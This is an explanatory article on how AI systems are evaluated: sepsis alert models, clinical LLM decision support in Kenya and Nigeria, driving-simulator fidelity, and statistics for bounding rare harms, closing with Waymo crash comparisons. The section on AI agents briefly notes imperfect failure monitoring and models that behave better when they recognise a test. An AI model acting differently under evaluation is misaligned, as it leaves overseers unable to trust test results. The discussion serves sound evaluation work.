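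Clinicians often learned nothing new even from correct alerts. According to Patient Safety Solutions, only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and missed by clinicians, judging by whether they received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases overall, so clinicians had treated roughly four in five of the flagged patients promptly.

Epic's calculations were correct. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its starting time differently, and Epic relied on billing codes. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model's test score could rise from predictions of what the doctor had just worked out, which do little for the patient.

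Epic released a second version in 2022 that corrected several of these faults. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Its area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, at least as good overall as the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported from its own tests. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90.

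Each health system had first tuned the new version on records of its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. A hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

False alarms are still a burden. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. The researchers excluded from the 60% figure patients who developed sepsis in their first hour with no blood count available, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour when there is no count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

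### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

The best-known evidence that a language model can help in a working clinic comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied Penda's tool AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check a clinical officer's notes during the visit. A green tick means the tool has found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore. A red warning interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can still disagree.

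Penda reached this design by trial and error. Officers had to click a button to use an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the checks automatic. Early tests of the new version produced too many red warnings about missing details of patients' histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Once the tool was in use, staff who watched officers at work found that it often answered too slowly to be useful. Engineers then cut the average delay to under three seconds.

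Penda randomly gave half of its officers access to the tool. For the other half, the tool ran in *shadow mode* (called a silent trial in medicine), recording its warnings without showing them. After a month, officers who could see the warnings were leaving almost as many red-flagged problems unresolved as those who could not. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, and showed each officer how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of unresolved warnings fell substantially, and the tool's effect on care grew.

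The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

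A team that included three of the study's authors then ran a randomised trial that measured what happened to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomised the 103 officers who treated them. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others.

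After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the control group's. Given the trial's results, a large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. Treatment failure was rarer than the team had expected, and detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

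The timing may also have hidden some benefit. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, and officers in that study had gradually learned to avoid mistakes that triggered red warnings. Any of them who joined the trial's control group may have kept those habits.

The tool does help in some cases. A clinician named Njeri said it had prompted her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis (Michigan Public, 2026). But a single case doesn't show how often the tool helps or misleads people.

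### Judging the notes or the patient

As in the earlier Penda study, reviewers in the trial preferred the notes of officers who had the tool. Across 2,000 visits, those officers had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. But the reviewers had not examined the patients, and a tool that checks notes could improve the notes more than the care.

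Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this possibility at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A clinic doctor then examined and treated the same patient before comparing the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Early in the study, a software error always put the original plan first, so the researchers used only the 491 later visits for this comparison. University doctors also reviewed some of the cases from the written notes alone.

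The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The university doctors preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The advice led health workers to drop some unnecessary laboratory tests for malaria but add unnecessary ones for anaemia and urinary infections. It did not significantly increase the number of cases of these conditions that they detected.

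Neither a reviewer nor a model that has only the notes can detect what the health worker failed to ask or notice. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its advice improved but still closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Missing information therefore explains only some of the failure.

The Nigerian result weakens the case for Penda's tool but doesn't refute it, because the circumstances differed. The health workers in Kano had less clinical training than Penda's officers, many of their patients were sicker than those they normally treat, and they received the model's advice after they had finished a plan. Still, the evidence that Penda's tool reduced errors comes from written notes, and that kind of evidence looked too favourable in Kano.

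### Following bad advice and overruling good advice

People who receive AI advice can ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and the Kenyan study found the first problem while the Nigerian study found the second. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions unjustified. Penda had addressed this problem with coaching in the earlier study, but the trial added no incentives to use the tool because it was meant to measure the effect under routine conditions.

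In Nigeria, the model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of all the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones, even though their training had warned them that the advice might be wrong. Coaching them to follow more of the advice would probably have changed more plans without improving them. Managers therefore need evidence that the advice is right for their own patients before they encourage staff to rely on it.

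Bad advice can make people fail at cases they would handle well alone. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how worried they were about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, participants did 96% to 120% worse. A drop of more than 100% implies that they worried more about the patients who were not in danger than about those who were. Almost all the participants were students, so experienced nurses might resist bad predictions better, but the researchers found that participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong.

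Sometimes the AI can work without the person. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, while the AI alone outperformed them in either case. An X-ray already contains most of what the AI needs, but a chatbot user's symptoms reach the model only if the user describes them. A patient at home therefore can't expect the 94.9% that the models scored on complete scenarios, even by following the advice exactly.

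Some failures are also easier to notice than others. A Thai nurse saw at once that the system had rejected a photograph, and the researchers could change what happened after a rejection. A missed sepsis case produces no alert, so a hospital discovers it only by checking later records. Penda's managers could find ignored warnings because the software stored each one with the officer's final notes. The chatbot user who was told to lie down in a dark room could not have known that someone else with the same symptoms had been told to get emergency care.

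## Where driving simulators differ from the road

The simulated patients in the chatbot study replaced one person in a conversation, but a driving simulator replaces the road, traffic, weather, sensors and usually the car. An error in simulating any of these can change a test's result.

### How a simulation runs

A simulation advances in short steps, such as a twentieth of a second. At each step, the simulator holds a description of the scene, including the shape of the road, the light and weather, and the position and speed of every object. It moves the other road users according to a script, a recording or a model of how people drive. It then calculates what the test car's sensors would register from the car's position. The sensors usually include cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The driving software processes the readings and issues commands for steering,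 throttle and brakes. A physics model calculates how the car would respond, and the next step begins from the car's new position.

In their 2026 review of research on the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test set-up into six components, all of which developers simplify: scenario, actors, perception, localization, actuation and control hardware.

Small features of the *scenario*, meaning the road and its surroundings, can alter how the car moves if a developer leaves them out or models them loosely. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a virtual copy of a California test track from hundreds of gigabytes of laser scans and photographs, down to the cracks in the road surface. Their simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modeled a slight uphill slope imprecisely.

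The *actors* in a simulator are the other road users. The simplest kind repeat a recorded path whatever the test car does, so a driver who would have braked in real life keeps going. Scripted actors can also be more hostile than real drivers. In a quarter of the scenarios in HUGSIM, a public driving simulator, one vehicle steers to collide with the test car. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded human drives in HUGSIM, and they scored 0.88 out of 1 without these added vehicles but 0.15 with them, because a replayed drive can't swerve or brake to avoid a collision.

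*Perception* differs in a simulator because the effects of low sun, shadows and reflections on real sensors are hard to reproduce. If the simulated sensor readings are too clean, the software may detect a pedestrian it would miss on the road. It may also miss a pedestrian it would detect on the road if the readings look unlike anything in its training data.

*Localization* is the car's estimate of its own position. A simulator can pass the exact position to the software, but a real car has to estimate it from satellite signals and its sensors. An error of half a metre could put the real car over a lane line that the simulated car would not cross.

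*Actuation* is how the car carries out commands. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) gave identical steering commands to a small robot car and its simulated twin. The simulated car's turning radius was 14% smaller than the real car's on right turns and 45% smaller on left turns. A simulated car that turns too tightly can clear an obstacle that the real car would clip.

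The last component, *control hardware*, is the computer that runs the driving software. Engineers often shrink a model to fit the computer in the vehicle, and the smaller model may behave differently, according to an engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of testing at nine companies. The smaller computer may also be slower. At 50 km/h, a car travels another 1.4 metres if its reaction is delayed by a tenth of a second.

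### Why small errors look harmless against a recording

An open-loop test uses a recording that does not respond to the car, so it can hide errors that a closed-loop test would reveal. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how.

Suppose the software makes a decision every half second and turns the car 0.2° too far to the left each time. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the car travels 5 metres between decisions.

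In the open-loop test, each decision starts from the human driver's position, in the middle of the lane and pointing the right way. Over 5 metres, the 0.2° error would carry the car 1.7 cm to the left (5 × sin 0.2° = 0.017 m). The recording then moves to the human driver's next position, where the software makes another 1.7 cm error.

In the closed-loop test, each decision starts where the last one left the car. After *n* decisions the car points 0.2*n*° too far left, and its distance from the middle of the lane is about 1.7 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1.7 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 cm.

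| Time driven | Error at each decision, open loop | Distance from the middle of the lane, closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1.7 cm | 1.7 cm |
| 2.5 seconds | 1.7 cm | 26 cm |
| 5 seconds | 1.7 cm | 96 cm |

A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 85 cm to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at 17 cm per second, it reaches the line in five seconds. Good driving software would correct the drift long before that. An open-loop test, which feeds the software a recording of a careful driver, can't show whether the software would do so, because the recording contains no views from the wrong part of the lane.

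In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla and colleagues (2018) compared two models with about the same average error in predicting recorded steering. When the models drove in a simulator, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed had made a large but brief steering error in a turn, which barely affected its average.

Gao and colleagues found that the gap still exists in leading models, which they tested on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores short driving plans made from recorded scenes, four models planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully. The team then ran those four and two others in closed-loop simulators built from real driving recordings. The six passed an average of 36% of turns, even though the closed-loop scoring was more lenient. Recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%.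 Collisions with other vehicles accounted for only about a tenth of the models' failures. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside it.

Gao and colleagues traced many of these failures to small errors in the car's heading. On turns that three models normally passed, they rotated the car by 4° as it entered the junction. Rotating it in the more harmful direction made the models fail 18% to 32% of the turns, while moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused only one failure in 176 runs. The team also tested 71 failed turns again, rotating the software's plans to cancel the car's heading error, usually by less than 2°. With this correction, 36 of the turns succeeded, compared with three when the team rotated the plans by the same amount in a random direction.

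Errors also build up on straight roads, but there the models usually steer back. In one simulator, four models passed 33% to 56% of turns but 87% to 91% of equally long straight stretches.

Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving much better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from both kinds of test. Across seven driving systems, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path did not correlate significantly with closed-loop performance. The paper also recounts that a simple model given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road ahead, once matched the best open-loop results on a well-known dataset.

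NAVSIM's score, which accounts for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, did far better. Its rank correlation with closed-loop scores was 0.90 across eight systems (1 would mean identical rankings). Some rankings still differed. For example, SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. Eight systems is a small sample, and the closed-loop scores came from a simulator, so the correlation doesn't establish that NAVSIM predicts how systems drive on real roads.

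More varied recordings may also help. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models on a broad range of traffic situations. The same model did worst in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, but a different model did best in each. Open-loop tests can also underrate a model. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they often penalise a sensible plan merely because the human driver chose another one.

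### False alarms and false confidence on a small car

A closed-loop simulator can still cause false alarms, by failing a car that would pass in reality, or false confidence, by passing one that would fail. Hardware-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop tests are meant to reduce both problems. The simplest set-up, *software-in-the-loop*, runs the actual driving software in an otherwise simulated world. These labels don't fully specify which components are real, so a tester has to do so. A vehicle-in-the-loop test, for example, may use real or simulated sensor readings.

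The 2025 experiment with the small robot car compared four setups on matching indoor courses. The first was software-in-the-loop. In the second, vehicle-in-the-loop, the real car drove around the room while its software received simulated sensor readings. The third, mixed reality, inserted virtual objects into the real car's sensor readings. The fourth used only real objects and sensors.

The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a neural network, trained on real camera images, that turned each image directly into driving commands. The other used lidar to detect obstacles and then planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. Neither system failed in any set-up on the easy course, and the lidar system also had no failures in a second, unfamiliar room. The set-ups disagreed in the other three comparisons:

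| Failed runs | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first row shows a false alarm. The camera system was trained on real images, and the simulated ones looked so different that the system drove off the course while avoiding obstacles. Using a real car made no difference, because the images were still simulated.

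The other two rows show false confidence. On the hard course, the real lidar system detected some obstacles too late. All eight real runs succeeded when the researchers gave the system the obstacles' exact positions, which suggests that perception caused the failures. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator probably did not reproduce the change in surroundings that disrupted the camera system.

The lidar system failed twice in the vehicle-in-the-loop test, compared with four times in the real runs. The car also hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different place. Comparing only the failure counts would make the simulator seem more accurate than it was.

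Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that their car was small, their courses were simple and their simulator's graphics were not photorealistic, all of which may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems, to a different degree, with full-size cars and industrial simulators. Each result in the table comes from only three to eight runs. Localization errors could not show up in the experiment because a motion-capture system tracked the real car to within a millimetre.

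### Simulated cases repeated with a full-size car

Fremont and colleagues had made a similar comparison with a full-size car in 2020. They used a Lincoln sedan running a January 2019 version of Apollo, an open-source driving system. In the test scenario, while the car turned right at a junction, a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated partway and then continued. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated, and simulated 1,294 combinations. In about 2% of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which the team counted as unsafe.

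The team chose two unsafe combinations and five safe ones and repeated them in 23 runs on the track with a pedestrian dummy. Setting up the equipment alone took eight people half a day.

| Verdict in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe | 1 run | 14 runs |

On the track, the car behaved unsafely in 62.5% of the runs the simulator had predicted would be unsafe, and safely in 93.3% of those it had predicted would be safe. The simulator was useful for finding faults because choosing combinations at random would probably have produced few unsafe runs in a day of track testing. Using the simulator, the team found five, including one in which the car hit the dummy.

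The single case of false confidence is harder to dismiss than one would expect from the 93.3% figure. In simulation, the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, a wider margin than in one of the two combinations the team had chosen as clearly safe. On the track, it came within 1.94 metres, a danger the team could not have foreseen from the simulated distance alone.

The simulator also gave far more safe verdicts than unsafe ones, so even a low error rate among the safe verdicts matters. If the track rates applied to all 1,294 combinations, about 16 of the 26 unsafe verdicts would be right and about 85 of the 1,268 safe verdicts would be wrong. The second number is probably too high, because the team picked three of the five safe combinations it tested on the track for being close to unsafe ones. But even at a fifth of that error rate, the simulator would miss about as many dangerous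 combinations as it found.

Some of the disagreement came from the track, where a team member started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. In five runs of one combination, the closest distance ranged from 3 to 14 metres. The car's path also varied when the team repeated identical simulations five times. The simulator always responded to the same inputs in the same way, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A single run, on the track or in simulation, is therefore weak evidence about a borderline case.

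Fremont and colleagues also looked for the cause of each unsafe run on the track. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. The simulator helped the team find real weaknesses in the software, but they concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee how the real car would behave.

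### How rarely researchers measure the whole gap

Few studies follow an error from the simulated sensors to the outcome of a test. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 179 tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and 132 directly compared simulated results with matching real ones. The reviewers sorted the measurements into four main kinds: sensor readings, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies measured at least two kinds, nine measured at least three, and three measured all four.

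Sensor readings were examined most often, in 107 studies, and safety outcomes least often, in 34. Better sensor readings do not necessarily make a test more accurate. A sharper simulated image may not change how the car behaves, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail if the car only just stops in time. A study that measures both images and collisions still has to show that the images affect the collisions.

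Localization, or how a car estimates its position, has had the least attention. Seven studies examined it, but none treated it as the main part of the gap between simulator and road. The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, and companies may have done more without publishing it.

The engineers and managers whom Song and colleagues interviewed judged a simulator by its purpose. A simulator can be good enough for testing how a car plans its route through traffic but unsuitable for testing whether it detects a cyclist in shadow. The interviewees considered perception particularly difficult to test. They could add new scenarios from road data, but had no established way to decide when their collection was realistic or complete enough. The study relied on only nine participants' descriptions of their own work, and the researchers recruited seven of them through existing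 contacts.

### Simulators learned from driving data

Developers increasingly build simulators from recordings instead of designing each street and vehicle by hand. One method reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions, so software can show what a car would have seen from a slightly different position. This makes the images much more realistic and allows closed-loop tests in scenes from real drives. The images degrade when the test car strays too far from the recorded route, because the original cameras never captured the view from there.

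Simulators can disagree even when their images are realistic. Gao and colleagues used three simulators that reconstruct real drives, yet one model passed 68% of turns in HUGSIM and 9% in AlpaSim. Five models had each been developed or evaluated by their makers in one of the three, and each did best in that one. They passed an average of 64% of turns there, compared with 36% in the other two. The simulators contain different turns, which may explain part of the difference, but developers also seem to fit their models to a particular simulator, much as they do with other benchmarks. Nobody tested the models on these turns in a real car, so the results do not show which simulator is closest to the road.

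A newer method uses a *world model*, a neural network that generates a scene and updates it as the car moves. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces camera images and lidar readings, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users. They can also replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different route. Because Genie 3 learned from a huge collection of ordinary videos, Waymo's model can generate situations that the company's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

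Waymo reports that the model stays realistic on new routes where reconstructions break down. Its evidence is a set of demonstration videos. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo's low crash rate on public roads doesn't show that the model is realistic either, since it reflects all of the company's testing, much of which predates the world model.

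Matching past recordings would not be enough to validate a world model, because the test car may do something the recorded car did not. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues recommends also checking whether the scene looks right from new viewpoints, whether other road users react plausibly, whether objects stay consistent over time, and whether the cameras and lidar agree. Waymo values its world model partly because it can simulate events that are almost impossible to record in quantity, but these events are also the hardest to check because there is little real data to compare them with.

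An unvalidated world model can still help engineers find faults. If the simulated car drives towards the elephant, they can examine the software's decisions for a cause that would also matter on the road. A pass is less informative, because the model may have made the elephant easier to detect or avoid than a real one. To estimate how often its cars would crash, Waymo would need to know how often such encounters occur and how reliably simulated outcomes match real ones.

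## How much testing it takes to measure rare harm

To measure how often a system causes harm, a tester has to count the harms that occur over a known amount of use. If harm is rare, the test may end before any occurs. The tester can still learn something about the rate from a test without harm, and can calculate how much with a short formula.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile, and what happens on one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of no death in one mile is 1 − *r*. The chance of none in *n* miles is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−*rn*) when *r* is small. A clean record becomes a 5% fluke when

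exp(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

If a car's rate of harm were above 3/*n* per mile, it would complete *n* clean miles less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say that *n* clean miles rule out rates above 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The probability that the rate is below 3/*n* may not be 95%, because it also depends on what was known about the car before the test.

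*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this bound to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover in about 12.5 years.

The 3 in the formula applies only if there are no deaths. It rises to 4.7 with one death and 6.3 with two, so a single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

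### Deaths during the test

A car exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over those 275 million miles. It would have only a 5% chance of causing none, so a car usually has to be much safer than human drivers to pass.

| Car's death rate compared with human drivers | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as high | 9 | 0.01% |
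| The same | 3 | 5% |
| Half | 1.5 | 22% |
| A tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

Whether the three deaths should be attributed to testing depends on what would have happened without the test. If people would otherwise have driven the same miles themselves, three deaths would have been expected anyway, so the test adds none.

But test miles don't always replace miles driven by people. A car that circles a city without a passenger replaces no trip. Even in commercial service, Waymo's cars are empty for 42% of their driving, according to City Journal. If the other 58% replaced trips in private cars, 275 million robotaxi miles would replace about 160 million human ones, on which people would have caused 1.7 deaths. A robotaxi as safe as a human driver would then add 1.3 deaths. It would add fewer if it replaced taxis, which also spend much of their time empty.

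The developer also can't know beforehand whether the car is as safe as a human driver. If it is three times as dangerous, driving the full distance would cause six more deaths than human drivers would. Some researchers argue that delay also causes deaths if it keeps a safer car off the road.

### Estimating a rate and proving an improvement

A test with no deaths gives only an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate, a tester has to count deaths. With *x* deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

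Proving a modest improvement takes even longer. If a car is 20% safer than human drivers, 5 billion test miles give only a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% requires 11 billion miles, which the same fleet would take about 500 years to drive. About 99 people would die over that distance, compared with about 124 with human drivers.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
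|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of proving a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Larger improvements take far fewer miles to prove. A car that is 80% safer would have an 87% chance of passing a test of about 580 million miles that allows at most two deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimated that proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. They also treated the human death rate as fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A car could have a lower death rate than human drivers had when its test began, but a higher one than they have when it ends.

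Within days of the RAND report, the safety engineer Bishop (2016) proposed in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that testers count crashes, shown in the table's last column, instead of deaths. Crashes are common enough to count within about a million miles, and driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from killing anyone. This works only if the car's crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers. A car that seldom crashed but never braked beforehand would look safe by its crash count despite doing badly on deaths.

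### Clean runs of an AI agent

The same bound applies to AI agents, with runs in place of miles. To rule out a harmful failure rate of 1 in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without such a failure. Runs are cheaper than road miles, and a tester can do thousands at once in a sealed network.

Even an agent that passes may still fail almost 100 times in a million runs, a number that a popular agent can reach quickly.

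The tester must also be able to recognize a failure. If monitoring catches only half of all failures, harm that occurs once in 10,000 runs is detected once in 20,000, and the tester needs 60,000 runs with no failure detected. Repeating a few tasks doesn't help much. If an agent does 100 tasks 300 times each, the tester may learn how it handles those tasks but little about how it would handle a new one. And if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, no number of test runs will put an upper limit on its failure rate in use.

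Liu and colleagues apply importance sampling, a reweighting method, to simulated traffic. The method can reduce the number of runs needed if the tester knows how often dangerous cases occur in use.

### New software and new cities

The bound assumes that the rate stays constant, but developers keep changing their systems. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that road testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Waymo's driverless mileage passed 220 million in March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and reached 271.3 million in June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need 16 months without a software change to collect 275 million miles on one version.

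Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases. It explains that splitting them into smaller groups would make the comparison with human drivers less precise, and that most of the miles are recent. Pooling fairly describes the fleet's record so far, but a dangerous fault in the newest release would barely affect the average at first.

Moving to a new city raises the same problem. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets where it operates have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Miles driven without an injury crash in Phoenix are therefore weaker evidence of safety in San Francisco than the same number driven in San Francisco.

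### Starting from earlier evidence

Aircraft engineers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025). They could not do enough test flights to show the reliability they needed, so they had to rely partly on other evidence. For a car, that evidence could include simulations, track tests and checks on a simple back-up system that brings the car to a safe stop.

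Bayesian inference combines earlier evidence with test results. The assessor assigns a probability to every possible death rate, then updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. In practice, nobody can justify such detailed starting probabilities, and the result depends heavily on them when there are few or no deaths.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less information. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for cars in which the assessor states only two things: how likely the car is to meet its design goal, and a floor below which no car's death rate could fall. The method then uses the probabilities that fit both statements and give the least favourable answer. If there were no deaths in testing, this means assuming that a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and that any other car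 has a death rate just above the one the assessor wants to rule out, because a car with a higher rate would be less likely to get through testing without a death.

Suppose the goal is for a car to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the earlier evidence makes the assessor 90% sure that the car meets it. Imagine 1,000 designs with equally good evidence. In the least favourable case, 900 just meet the goal and 100 are about as dangerous as human drivers. If each design is driven 69 million miles, about 893 of the 900 good designs will have no deaths, but so will about 47 of the 100 bad ones. Of the 940 designs with clean records, 893, or 95%, are good, so a clean record raises the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95% in this case.

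After a quarter of RAND's distance, the assessor can therefore be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. But earlier evidence had already made the assessor 90% sure, so the road test added only five percentage points. If that evidence overstated the car's safety, the same clean record justifies much less confidence.

| Confidence the earlier evidence really justifies | Confidence after 69 million clean miles | Clean miles needed for 95% |
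|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 69 million |
| 50% | 68% | 273 million |
| 10% | 19% | 476 million |

An assessor who relied on a simulator that overstated the system's performance might claim 90% confidence when only 50% was justified. They would then stop the test 200 million miles early, and the clean test record would not reveal the mistake.

Under the same assumptions, one death raises the required test distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the least favourable case is that cars meeting the goal are almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this car isn't one of them.

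Incomplete records can also make a system look safer than it is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either approves the car's next move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed, not how. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

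Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much more testing a system needs after a change, given the miles the old version has driven. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million clean miles, and if 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million the old version needed because that version started with strong direct evidence that it met the design goal, whereas the new one has only a fairly weak assurance that it is no worse than its predecessor. The same reasoning applies when the system moves to a new city.

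### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo has the largest public record for testing any of this. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers on the same kinds of street in the same areas. It counts every crash involving its cars, regardless of fault.

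| Severity of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The figures exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

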